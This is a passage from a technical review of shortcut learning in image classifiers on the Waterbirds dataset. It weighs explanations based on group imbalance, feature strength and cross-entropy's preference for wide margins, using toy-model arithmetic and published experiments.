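Puli and colleagues' objection that the bird alone could bring the loss to zero holds for any group sizes. A network that used only the bird and gave every picture a margin of 10 would have a loss of about 0.00005 in all four groups. Skew reduces how much mistakes on the minority add to the average loss, but they still add more than correct predictions would.

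The standard ERM run fits this objection well. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so it had not sacrificed accuracy on the minority to fit the majority, but it failed on new pictures. Once the loss on every training picture is close to zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to their minimum, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct.

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard conditions. This is true of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. It is nearly true of MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where ERM scored 65.7% and group DRO 66.4%. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO scored 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, a difference far too large to be sampling error in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues do not explain this difference. Perhaps the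 group weights affected which of the many networks with near-zero loss the training reached, in which case the objection holds for the minimum of the loss but not for the path training takes to reach it.

Idrissi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from reweighting examples alone. If a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, unregularised training ends at the same classifier whatever positive weights the examples have. Deleting examples can change that classifier, which may be why their balanced subsets needed no extra regularisation.

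### Ambiguous pictures and what remains unexplained

Defenders of the averaging view can reply that the network's only input is pixels. Some birds are small or partly hidden, and 4,795 pictures are too few for the network to learn every species well, so the half-hidden bird is a realistic case.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. The best group DRO network of Sagawa and colleagues classifies at least 91.4% of each test group correctly. I assume that 91.4% is the highest accuracy possible from the bird alone, and that the strength of the evidence (on a logarithmic scale) follows a bell curve of the same width for both classes. The table compares the classifier that would be best for the training proportions under these assumptions with the ERM network whose error rates are given in their slides.

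| Group | Calculated error | Error of the ERM network |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 23% | 21% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56% | 40% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2% | 5% |

The patterns are similar. Moderate ambiguity combined with the training proportions can produce an error rate this high, even if most of the misclassified gulls are recognisable on a neutral background.

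Other ERM networks fit the calculation less well. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training without group labels, reports errors of 27.4% on waterbirds on land and 26.7% on landbirds on water. These rates should be far apart if the network weighted the evidence by the training proportions, because waterbirds on land are much rarer. The tuned network of Idrissi and colleagues has a worst-group error of 14.5%, about a quarter of the calculated 56%. The reply is also incomplete for a network that fits every training picture, because the training loss then leaves no ambiguity. It works best for networks that a strong penalty or a short training run keeps from fitting every picture.

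Worst-group accuracy can also vary when researchers hold group sizes fixed. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to choose small training sets, compared subsets of Waterbirds with the same number of pictures from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 52.2% after training on subsets of difficult pictures and 64.0% after training on subsets of easy ones.

The averaging view explains why a network that cannot yet recognise the birds can lower its average loss by using the background, but not why it still cannot recognise them after one epoch. Recognising the birds would reduce the loss further than using the background, for the majority groups as well as the minority, so the group sizes alone don't explain why the network learns the background first.

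## The view that the background is learned first because its signal is stronger

Gradient descent learns a feature faster when the feature takes large values, because a small change in its weight then changes the score a lot. On this view, the background is such a feature because it fills most of the picture. The network starts to rely on it early, which leaves less error to reduce by learning to use the bird.

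### A toy model and its first step

Puli and colleagues built an artificial task in which simple arithmetic shows the effect. Each example is a list of d numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ₁, δ₂, …]

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number is the shortcut, Bz, which stands for the background. Here z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise, and B sets the size of the shortcut. The second number is y itself, a perfect core feature that stands for the bird. The remaining d − 2 numbers are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Puli and colleagues set ρ = 0.9, B = 10 and d = 300, and trained on 1,000 examples.

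A linear model gives each number a weight and adds up the results. With all weights at zero, every margin is zero and the loss has a steepness of 0.5 on every example. The first step then changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times the number that the weight multiplies:

- For the core feature, this average is y · y = 1.
- For the shortcut, it is B(2ρ − 1) = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
- For each noise coordinate, it is zero on average, and typically about 0.03 in size with 1,000 examples.

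The gradient on the shortcut's weight is thus eight times the gradient on the core feature's weight. The shortcut's value is also ten times as large, so after one step the shortcut contributes B²(2ρ − 1) = 80 units to the score for every unit from the core feature. Leaving out the noise, matched examples have a margin of 81 units and mismatched ones a margin of −79.

With B = 1, the pull on the shortcut would be 0.8, or 0.9 with the 95% match of Waterbirds. Both are less than the pull on the core feature. Skew alone therefore cannot make the pull on the shortcut stronger than the pull on a perfectly predictive core feature of the same size. The explanation differs from the averaging view on this point.

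Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a more general version for very wide networks. If α is the share of matched examples, the shortcut dominates early training when

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

In the toy model, the background has strength B² and the bird has strength 1. If the background is strong enough, the expected margin is positive on matched examples and negative on mismatched ones for a while. On Waterbirds, where 2α − 1 is 0.9, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird for this to happen.

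The shortcut's lead in the toy model is temporary. Its contribution to the score levels off near log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, where increasing it further would raise the loss on mismatched examples by as much as it lowered the loss on matched ones. The loss then has a steepness of 0.1 on the matched 90% of examples and 0.9 on the mismatched 10%, so the pull on the core feature is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, down from 0.5 at the start. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general factor by which the pull shrinks, 4ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of matched examples. It is 0.36 here and 0.19 when 95% of examples match.

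The core feature therefore grows slowly but keeps growing. With unlimited data and very small steps, the shortcut's contribution reaches 2.0 after about 0.2 units of training time (step size times number of steps). The core feature needs about 10 units to outweigh the shortcut on mismatched examples. Without the shortcut, the core feature would have reached the same size in about 4.5 units. The order is the same on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the shortcut. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the network learns the colour rapidly at the start, and the digit's shape becomes dominant only later.

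A delay can still do lasting damage when data are limited, if the model memorises the mismatched examples first.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

The idea predates this toy model. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined a feature's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. In one of the paper's datasets, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Either half alone predicted the label perfectly. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the pictures, the network's performance fell to chance. Shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the network was not using them at all. On artificial data, networks relied only on the simplest feature even when it allowed at most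 95% accuracy and other features allowed 100%.

The digit experiment was more extreme than Waterbirds because the shortcut had no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it with versions in which the shortcut held in 99% and 95% of examples, and their networks learned to recognise the photographs well.

Gradient starvation describes how learning one feature can hinder the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended it to features of unequal strength. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes little to the learning of any other. The paper proves, for two interacting features in a linearised network with a weight penalty, that strengthening the stronger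 feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The effect therefore changes what the network has learned by the end of training, as well as how fast it learns.

Proofs of this kind usually treat the network as linear in its weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a network with one hidden layer without this simplification. In their data, the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign (the core feature), so neither coordinate is useful alone, while a third coordinate is a linear shortcut. The shortcut's weights first align with the signs of the output weights, then grow exponentially. Their growth slows once the network classifies the majority examples by wide margins, but the core feature stays suppressed. The proof of this last phase requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. They have preliminary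 evidence that when this share stays constant, as the 5% in Waterbirds does, the network eventually learns the core feature too, without forgetting the shortcut.

A shortcut can do harm even when the network does not clearly learn it first. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features of exactly controlled complexity, and found that even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature considerably slowed learning of the core feature. For one family of features, the network learned both at the same time. This matters for remedies such as Just Train Twice, which look for minority examples among the model's early mistakes.

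### Changing the strength of the background

The toy model separates how often the shortcut is right (ρ) from how strong it is (B). *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these predictivity and availability, and defines a feature as more available if a model can extract and use it more easily. Its experiments vary availability while keeping predictivity fixed, so they can test the explanation directly.

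In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried information about the label. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was sufficiently larger, the network relied more on the circle even though the square's colour predicted the label better.

Hermann and colleagues then made the background more predictive in Waterbirds pictures. As they did so, the network's accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much faster than the best possible classifier's. They could raise this accuracy again by enlarging the bird or by removing patches of the background or its colour, without changing how often bird and background matched. The same happened in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Group sizes cannot account for these differences, so this is the best evidence that the strength of the background matters.

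Fazla and Hashemi tracked what a ResNet-50 learns first on Waterbirds itself. Every few epochs, they gave it the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone, and recorded the average logits. The logits for the background levelled off much sooner than those for the bird. This fits the results after one epoch of ERM, when the network behaves almost like the background-only rule. However, they measured only landbirds on land.

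### The kernel analysis

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use the neural tangent kernel to analyse the speed of learning. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a small gradient step on picture x′ changes the score of picture x. It is large when the two scores depend on the weights in similar ways. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes it possible to calculate the course of training.

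For a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. In the toy model it is

k(x, x′) = B²zz′ + yy′ + noise = ±100 ± 1 + noise

A step on a gull over the sea therefore raises the score of almost every picture with a water background, whatever bird it shows.

The kernel also divides the training error into separate patterns, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. Under the squared-error loss, the error in a pattern after time t is

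remaining error = initial error × exp(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first. Without the noise, the toy model has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 100.6 and 0.36. The first is almost purely the shortcut, and the second is the part of the core feature that the shortcut does not predict. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the first pattern, it has removed less than 2% of the error in the second.

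Lim and colleagues ask where large eigenvalues come from in data that form clusters, such as one cluster for each group. Cluster k has a share π_k of the examples, a centre μ_k and some spread around it. For a linear network, if the centres are perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

λ_k = V + π_k‖μ_k‖²

V is the average variance within the clusters, and ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of the cluster's centre from zero. The eigenvalue therefore grows with the cluster's size and signal strength. Landbirds on land have 62 times as many training pictures as waterbirds on land, so their second term is 62 times as large at equal signal strength.

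Clusters in real data are not perpendicular. For example, a gull in a forest resembles a landbird in a forest because the two pictures share most of their pixels. Lim and colleagues show that when two centres are close, the direction that distinguishes them has a small eigenvalue. The network is therefore slow to learn the distinction that the minority groups depend on.

A slow pattern could still catch up if training ran long enough, but a second result shows why large clusters can keep their influence. Under the squared-error loss, the best linear model gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

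w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

If V is zero, the share π_k cancels, and the model fits small and large clusters equally well. The table applies the formula to the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds, with perpendicular centres at a distance of 1. A perfect fit would give a score of size 1 at each centre.

| Variance within clusters | Landbirds on land (73.0%) | Waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
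|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

A weight on any direction also multiplies the random variation of all the other pictures along that direction, which adds error. The better fit outweighs this error only if the cluster is large, so the model that minimises the average error keeps the weight low for a small cluster.

This result also counters a theorem by Hermann and colleagues, who found no bias towards available features in linear networks. Their proof assumes very little variation within each class, which Lim and colleagues consider unrealistic for real pictures. However, the result brings the explanation closer to the averaging view, because the final weights depend on cluster size and variation within clusters makes the background useful, much as half-hidden birds do. Lim and colleagues also argue, against Puli and colleagues, that a preference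 for wide margins cannot be the only cause.

### Predictability and availability on Waterbirds

To test the analysis on real networks, Lim and colleagues define two measures for any way g of labelling the pictures with +1 and −1. Predictability is the average of y · g, which is 1 when g always agrees with the true label. (The values they list are match rates, the share of pictures on which the two agree.) Availability measures how well g lines up with the patterns that the network learns fastest:

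availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of pictures, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Availability is high when pictures with the same label in g have large kernel values with each other.

They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and chose g to imitate its mistakes. The network predicted "waterbird" for 93% of waterbirds on water, 47% of waterbirds on land, 24% of landbirds on water and 0.6% of landbirds on land. Their "shortcut label" follows the network's majority prediction in each group, so it is +1 for waterbirds on water and −1 for everything else. It matches the true label 98.7% of the time.

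The shortcut label had higher availability than the true label, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The average difference after 1,000 updates was 0.0153 with cross-entropy, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs. The difference was clearer with the squared-error loss, at 0.0182 with a spread of 0.0079. The shortcut label also differs from the true label only on waterbirds on land, which would make up about six of the 500 training pictures in each measurement. Because it is not a label for the background itself, its higher availability does not show that the background is more available than the bird.

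Lim and colleagues tested the pure background label in a ResNet-18 without pretraining, on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The network learned this label more slowly than the true one at first, although its final predictions were closer to the background label. It began by predicting landbird, the larger class, for every image, so it learned the class imbalance before the background.

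Lim and colleagues' saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a given pattern, seem to support the theory more. On Waterbirds, the patterns with large eigenvalues depend mainly on the background. But the maps come from a small network with two convolutional layers and cover a few example pictures. They show that the background can dominate early learning in a simple network, which may not be true of a network that already has features for birds.

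### Training a network to predict the background

If any network learns backgrounds more easily than birds, training it to predict the background instead of the bird should remove the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. The table compares worst-group accuracy on the two tasks.

| Match in training | Predicting the bird | Predicting the background |
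|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 36.1% |

The results are almost the same whether classifiers are trained to predict the bird or the background. All three background classifiers reached at least 92.7% worst-group accuracy on scenes without a bird, so they had learned to recognise the backgrounds. Birds that did not match the background caused their errors.

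In the toy model, this result fits poorly with a much stronger background signal. Suppose the background is ten times as strong as the bird and the match is 95%. On the reversed task, the background then contributes 100 units to the score after the first step and the bird only 0.9. Matched pictures would have a margin of 100.9 and mismatched ones 99.1, so the bird should hardly matter. But in the experiment, raising the match from 50% to 95% lowered the background classifier's worst-group accuracy by 15.8 points, nearly as much as the 18.1-point drop for the bird classifier.

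The assumption that the two features are equally strong fits better. With B = 1 and a match of 95%, the first step gives matched examples a margin of 1.9 units and mismatched ones only 0.1, whichever feature defines the label. The core feature slightly outweighs the background, but mismatched examples are so close to the boundary that small disturbances can push them across it.

The two tasks are only roughly symmetric. Exceptions make up 5% of each class in the standard task, but in the reversed task they make up 15% of the water scenes and 1.6% of the land scenes. The gap between 73.8% and 77.4% is also small enough to be sampling error. Neither point explains why a supposedly weak feature lowers accuracy so much.

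The claim that backgrounds are intrinsically simpler therefore does not hold for this network. The claim is also imprecise, because researchers disagree about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions, including low spatial frequency and how well a linear probe can read a feature from the network before training. Under the second definition, simplicity depends on both the feature and the starting network, so a claim that uses it can still be consistent with the result of the reversed task. ImageNet contains many categories of birds, so pretraining could easily make a bird as available to the network as the background.

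Another experiment by Lim and colleagues supports this version. They trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats, with the animal's colour as the shortcut. Without pretraining, the shortcut label was more available than the true one, and the network relied on it. After pretraining on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, the true label was more available and the network relied on it more.

Relative strength can thus explain why shrinking the background helps and why pretraining changes the result. It explains less well why the network learns the background first on Waterbirds, if the two features are about equally available. It would help to repeat Fazla and Hashemi's measurement on the reversed task, where the background is the right answer. If the background logits still level off first, the network's reliance on the bird must have some cause other than the order of learning. If the bird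 logits level off first, the order depends on the task, and a fixed difference in strength between birds and backgrounds cannot explain it.

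## The view that cross-entropy prefers wide margins to the right feature

To explain shortcuts that survive long training, Puli and colleagues look at the end of training. Wider margins keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after a model has classified every training example correctly, and the model can get wide margins from a strong shortcut with smaller weights than it would need with the core feature. The order of learning does not explain these shortcuts, because a feature that the network learns slowly can still catch up.

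### Why gradient descent tends towards the maximum margin

Training data are linearly separable if some set of weights gives every example a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and gradient descent keeps enlarging them. The predicted class depends only on the sign of the score, so only the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another, affects it.

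When margins are wide, the loss on an example is close to exp(−margin), and the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all of the total loss. Suppose two sets of weights, each of length 1, have smallest margins of 0.3 and 0.2. (The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.) Scaling both sets to length 10 increases these margins to 3 and 2, with losses of 0.05 and 0.13. At length 50, the margins are 15 and 10, and the second loss is about 150 times the first. As the weights grow, the direction whose smallest margin is widest eventually has the lowest loss, even if another direction has wider margins on most examples.

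The same direction also reaches any given margin with the smallest weights. To raise its smallest margin to 1, the first set needs a length of 3.3 and the second a length of 5. The maximum-margin classifier is therefore the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the direction of this solution for linear models on separable data. It does so without any explicit penalty on large weights.

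This objective has no term for whether a feature defines the label. To produce a margin of 1, a feature with values of ±10 needs a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared norm, while a feature with values of ±1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1.

### A worked case with 50 exceptions

In Puli and colleagues' toy model, the core feature is the label, ±1, and the shortcut is ±B. Take B = 10 and 1,000 training examples, of which 950 are matched and 50 are exceptions, where the shortcut has the opposite sign to the label. Each example also has 10,000 noise coordinates, whose squares add up to about 10,000. The noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular, weights along one exception's noise vector would change only that exception's margin. Adding m to the margin this way increases the squared norm of the weights by m²/10,000.

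Let s be the shortcut's contribution to the margin of a matched example, and c the core feature's. If only the exceptions use noise, margins of exactly 1 require

matched examples: s + c = 1

exceptions: −s + c + m = 1

Together these give m = 2s, so the squared norm is

s²/100 + c² + 50 × (2s)²/10,000 = 0.03s² + (1 − s)²

It is lowest at s = 1/1.03, or about 0.97.

| Solution | Shortcut, s | Core feature, c | Noise per exception, m | Squared norm |
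|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal parts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Shortcut and noise | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.030 |
| Cheapest mixture | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 0.029 |

The cheapest mixture costs about a thirty-fourth as much as the core feature alone. (Using some noise for the matched examples too would lower the cost to 0.026 and the shortcut's contribution to 0.80, but the core feature would still contribute only about 0.03.)

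All 1,000 training examples have a margin of 1, so the problem doesn't show up in the training set. A new exception has different noise, so it lacks the 1.94 that fitting the noise added to each training exception's margin. Its margin averages 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.14 from its own noise, so the model will almost certainly misclassify it. A new matched example has an average margin of 1 with the same standard deviation, so the model will almost certainly classify it correctly.

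With k exceptions and D noise coordinates, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature as long as

1/B² + 4k/D < 1

More exceptions or fewer noise coordinates make the shortcut more expensive. Here it would take nearly 2,500 exceptions to tip the balance.

### The theorem and its proof

Puli and colleagues prove a version that does not assume perpendicular noise. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions and d the total number of coordinates. There are constants N₀, C₁ and C₂ such that, for n > N₀, the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier than the core feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if

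- k < n/10, so that exceptions are rare;
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), so that there is enough noise to fit each exception separately;
- B > C₂ √(d/k), so that the shortcut is strong.

The average margin of new exceptions is then negative, and the classifier gets at most half of them right.

The proof compares two costs, the first being that of a classifier that uses the shortcut and noise but not the core feature. Its noise weights are a multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's own noise then adds to its margin in proportion to d, while chance overlaps with other examples grow only as √d. With enough coordinates, a slightly larger weight on the shortcut offsets the overlaps. In the worked case, this classifier has a cost of 0.03.

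The other is a lower limit on the cost of every classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues derive it with convex duality, but averaging is enough in the worked case. If every margin is at least 1, so is the average margin:

c + 0.9s + (contribution of the average noise) ≥ 1

For these classifiers, s is at most c, so the first two terms add up to at most 1.9c. The average of 1,000 noise vectors has a squared length of 10. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared norm is then at least 1/(1.9² + 10), or about 0.07, which is more than twice 0.03. The maximum-margin classifier must therefore rely more on the shortcut.

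Unlike explanations based on oversized networks, the argument does not need more weights than examples. Suppose the worked case had 20,000 examples, about twice the number of weights, and still had 50 exceptions. Some matched examples would have unlucky overlaps, and covering them would raise the cost of the shortcut solution to roughly 0.15. But the lower limit for classifiers that favour the core feature would also rise, to 0.22, which is still higher.

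The guarantee holds only for very large problems. In the proof, C₂ is about 0.7 but C₁ is about 5.6 million, so one exception among 1,000 examples would require about 45 million coordinates. If the model must also have fewer weights than examples, the training set would need more than 100 million examples. These constants come from general-purpose inequalities and are probably very loose. The theorem proves that the effect exists, but experiments are needed to show whether it matters at ordinary sizes.

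### Simulations, and how Waterbirds differs

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 toy examples with 300 coordinates each, then reversed the correlation in the test set so that only 10% of examples matched. The model classified every training example correctly, with a final loss of about one billionth, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. It classified about 90% of new matched examples correctly, but only about 30% of new exceptions. A small neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 coordinates each, also stayed below 40% test accuracy.

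The failure does not occur in every setting. In another run, with 200 coordinates and 1,000 examples, the linear model gave the shortcut some weight and still reached 100% test accuracy. A positive weight on the shortcut does no harm if the core feature contributes more.

An ordinary penalty on large weights did not solve the problem. With 800 coordinates, a very small penalty brought test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. Puli and colleagues explain that a tight limit on the weights favours the feature that lowers the loss most per unit of weight, which is the shortcut. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, where a strongly penalised ERM run had much lower worst-group accuracy than their standard run.

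In other respects, the Waterbirds networks do not behave like the classifier in the theorem. The theorem predicts at most 50% accuracy on new exceptions, but the standard ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues got more than half of each minority group right, so it evidently relied more on the bird than the theorem's classifier does. The drift towards the maximum margin also starts only after a network has separated the training data, and after one epoch their network still misclassified most of the training pictures in its worst group. Its heavy use of the background at that stage must have another cause.

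### Uniform margins and the margin-control losses

The maximum-margin problem requires every margin to be at least 1 but allows wider ones. Puli and colleagues prove that requiring equal margins removes the shortcut from the toy model. When there are fewer coordinates than examples, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin b has, with probability 1, weight b on the core feature and zero on everything else. Any weight on the shortcut would create a gap between the margins of matched examples and exceptions, and the noise has too few coordinates to cancel that gap exactly on every example.

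In the worked case, with 10,000 noise coordinates and 1,000 examples, the mixture of shortcut and noise also gives every training example a margin of 1. As Puli and colleagues acknowledge, uniform margins therefore do not guarantee that a model uses the core feature when there are more weights than examples. A ResNet-50 has thousands of weights for every training picture in Waterbirds, so the theorem does not cover fine-tuning it on that dataset.

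Puli and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds anyway, with four "margin-control" losses that fall as the margin grows to some target and rise beyond it. In the table, m is the margin, f is the score, and u, T and λ are settings that the researcher chooses. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. They chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy for the first of these columns, and by average validation accuracy with equal weight on the two classes for the second.

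| Loss | Change to cross-entropy | Selected by worst group | Selected by class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| σ-stitch | Replaces m with 2u − m once m exceeds u | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Marg-log | Adds λ log(1 + f²) | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| σ-damp | Replaces m with m/(1 + exp(m/T)) | 78.6% | 74.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | Adds λf² | 80.5% | 78.7% |

In spectral decoupling, for example, with λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. An example with a margin of 5 has a cross-entropy of only 0.007 but a penalty of 2.5, so training reduces its margin. A model that relies on the background has wide margins on matched pictures and narrow ones on exceptions, and the penalty discourages this difference.

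All four losses beat ERM, by 5 to 10 points when group labels were used for model selection, but the evidence for the explanation is modest. Each figure averages only two training runs. Unlike plain ERM, the margin-control losses also had separate settings for the two classes, because landbirds greatly outnumber waterbirds. Settings that favour waterbirds would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land even if the network used the background as much as before, so some of the gain may come from correcting the class imbalance. The ERM network that Idrissi and colleagues tuned also did better than all four, reaching 85.5%.

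Puli and colleagues offer an explanation for such strong ERM results. On CelebA's portraits, they found that changing the learning rate and weight penalty changed ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best network came from epoch 13 of a run with high values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 on both matched pictures and exceptions. They argue that large, unstable steps kept the margins from growing, which had an effect similar to margin control. This is plausible, but larger weight penalties made results worse in the toy model, so the benefit probably depends on the instability and not on the penalty alone.

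The success of spectral decoupling also does not show which explanation is right, because both predict an improvement on Waterbirds. *Gradient Starvation* introduced this penalty to keep one feature from slowing the learning of another. Puli and colleagues point out that the paper's theory assumes nearly perpendicular training examples, and that the penalty still works in the toy model, where the examples are not nearly perpendicular.

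### Whitening the features

A more direct test is to change how large a weight the classifier needs to use each feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) do this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* for linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted on the features of a frozen network.

The covariance matrix of the features records how much each one varies and how they vary together. Its eigenvectors are directions in which the features are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along one of them. Let vₖ be the weight on direction k times the standard deviation along it, which measures how much that direction moves the score. The squared norm of the weights is then

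‖w‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

A direction with a variance of 100 needs only a hundredth of the squared weight that a direction with a variance of 1 needs to have the same effect on the score. An ordinary penalty on large weights favors the high-variance direction by the same factor, so the preference does not depend on training long enough to reach the maximum margin.

Whitening removes the preference. It centres the features, rotates them into uncorrelated directions and divides each direction by its standard deviation. Every eigenvalue that was not zero becomes 1, and the cost becomes v₁² + v₂² + …, which is proportional to the average squared margin. The maximum-margin problem on whitened data therefore amounts to

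minimise the average of mᵢ² subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example i

Margins wider than 1 now increase the loss, and weights that give every example a margin of exactly 1 are optimal if they exist. In the toy model with fewer coordinates than examples, the uniform-margin theorem then implies that the classifier uses only the core feature.

Holstege and colleagues also analyse a version with more noise coordinates than examples, in which the core feature and the shortcut both vary a little from example to example. When each has a standard deviation of 0.1 times its average size and the match is 90%, the formulas give a contribution of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the shortcut, however strong the shortcut is, which is nearly the reverse of the worked case. The method breaks down when the number of noise coordinates is close to the number of examples, because whitening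 then greatly magnifies directions that hardly vary. In practice, Holstege and colleagues limit this problem by using an adjusted estimate of the variances.

For Waterbirds, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and then fitted probes to its training-set features, repeating both steps ten times. Probes on whitened features had worst-group accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher on average than probes on unprocessed features. Whitening used no group labels, and the validation set had the same skew as the training set, so the gain did not come from balanced data. The scale of the features therefore strongly affects how a last layer combines them.

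The comparison with standardisation is harder to explain. Standardisation divides each feature by its standard deviation but leaves the correlations between features in place. Holstege and colleagues found that it also moved the classifier away from high-variance directions, though less than whitening did. If those directions were the whole problem, standardisation should have helped somewhat. Instead, it scored 23.6 points below whitening and about 10 points below no preprocessing. Removing the correlations must matter in some way the cost formula alone does not capture.

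Holstege and colleagues note that whitening can help only if the spurious feature lies in high-variance directions. They changed only the last layer, so their result does not show that a preference for small weights shapes the features during fine-tuning.

### Shortcuts without a reward for wide margins

If the shortcut arose only because cross-entropy rewards wide margins, a loss that does not reward them, such as squared error, should remove it. With labels of ±1, squared error equals (1 − margin)², so it is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises on either side.

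Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling. Test accuracy was about 82% with all three losses, but the predictions agreed slightly more often, about 83% of the time, with the label they had built to imitate the network's mistakes. They also prove that, for linear models, as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, all the weights shrink towards zero but their proportions approach those of the squared-error solution. Since large groups have more influence on that solution, controlling the margin does not necessarily remove the shortcut.

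The experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit. Lim and colleagues report accuracy over the whole test set, in which waterbirds on land make up 11% of the pictures. A gain of 10 points on that group would raise overall accuracy by only about one point. Lim and colleagues also fixed λ at 0.1, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned separate targets for the two classes.

The proof covers linear models with unlimited data, and the influence of group size depends on variation within each group. In Puli and colleagues' toy model, the core feature has no such variation and alone brings the squared error to zero, so the two results are compatible. Lim and colleagues show that noisy features can produce a shortcut without any reward for wide margins. This makes the averaging view plausible again, but it does not refute the claim about a perfect core feature.

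### How close trained classifiers come to the maximum margin

Convergence to the maximum margin is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited training, and the guaranteed rate is very slow. After t steps of gradient descent, the difference in direction between the learned weights and the maximum-margin solution shrinks at worst in proportion to log(log t)/log t. This ratio is 0.28 after 1,000 steps and still 0.19 after a million.

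In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested on real features whether a retrained last layer converges to the maximum-margin classifier. They had suspected that moving towards the maximum margin helps retrained last layers, the opposite of what Puli and colleagues argue for ordinary training. On Waterbirds and other datasets, they retrained the last layer on held-out examples with unpenalised cross-entropy and compared its direction with that of the exact maximum-margin classifier. The two directions still differed clearly after ten times the usual number of steps.

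Hill and colleagues also tested whether the smallest margin in each group of held-out examples predicts accuracy on the same group in the test set. On Waterbirds, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.29. Their measure excludes misclassified examples, so it misses the worst failures, and the correlations come from only three training runs per dataset. These results are weak evidence about margins in general, but they do count against the smallest margin as a practical predictor of robustness.

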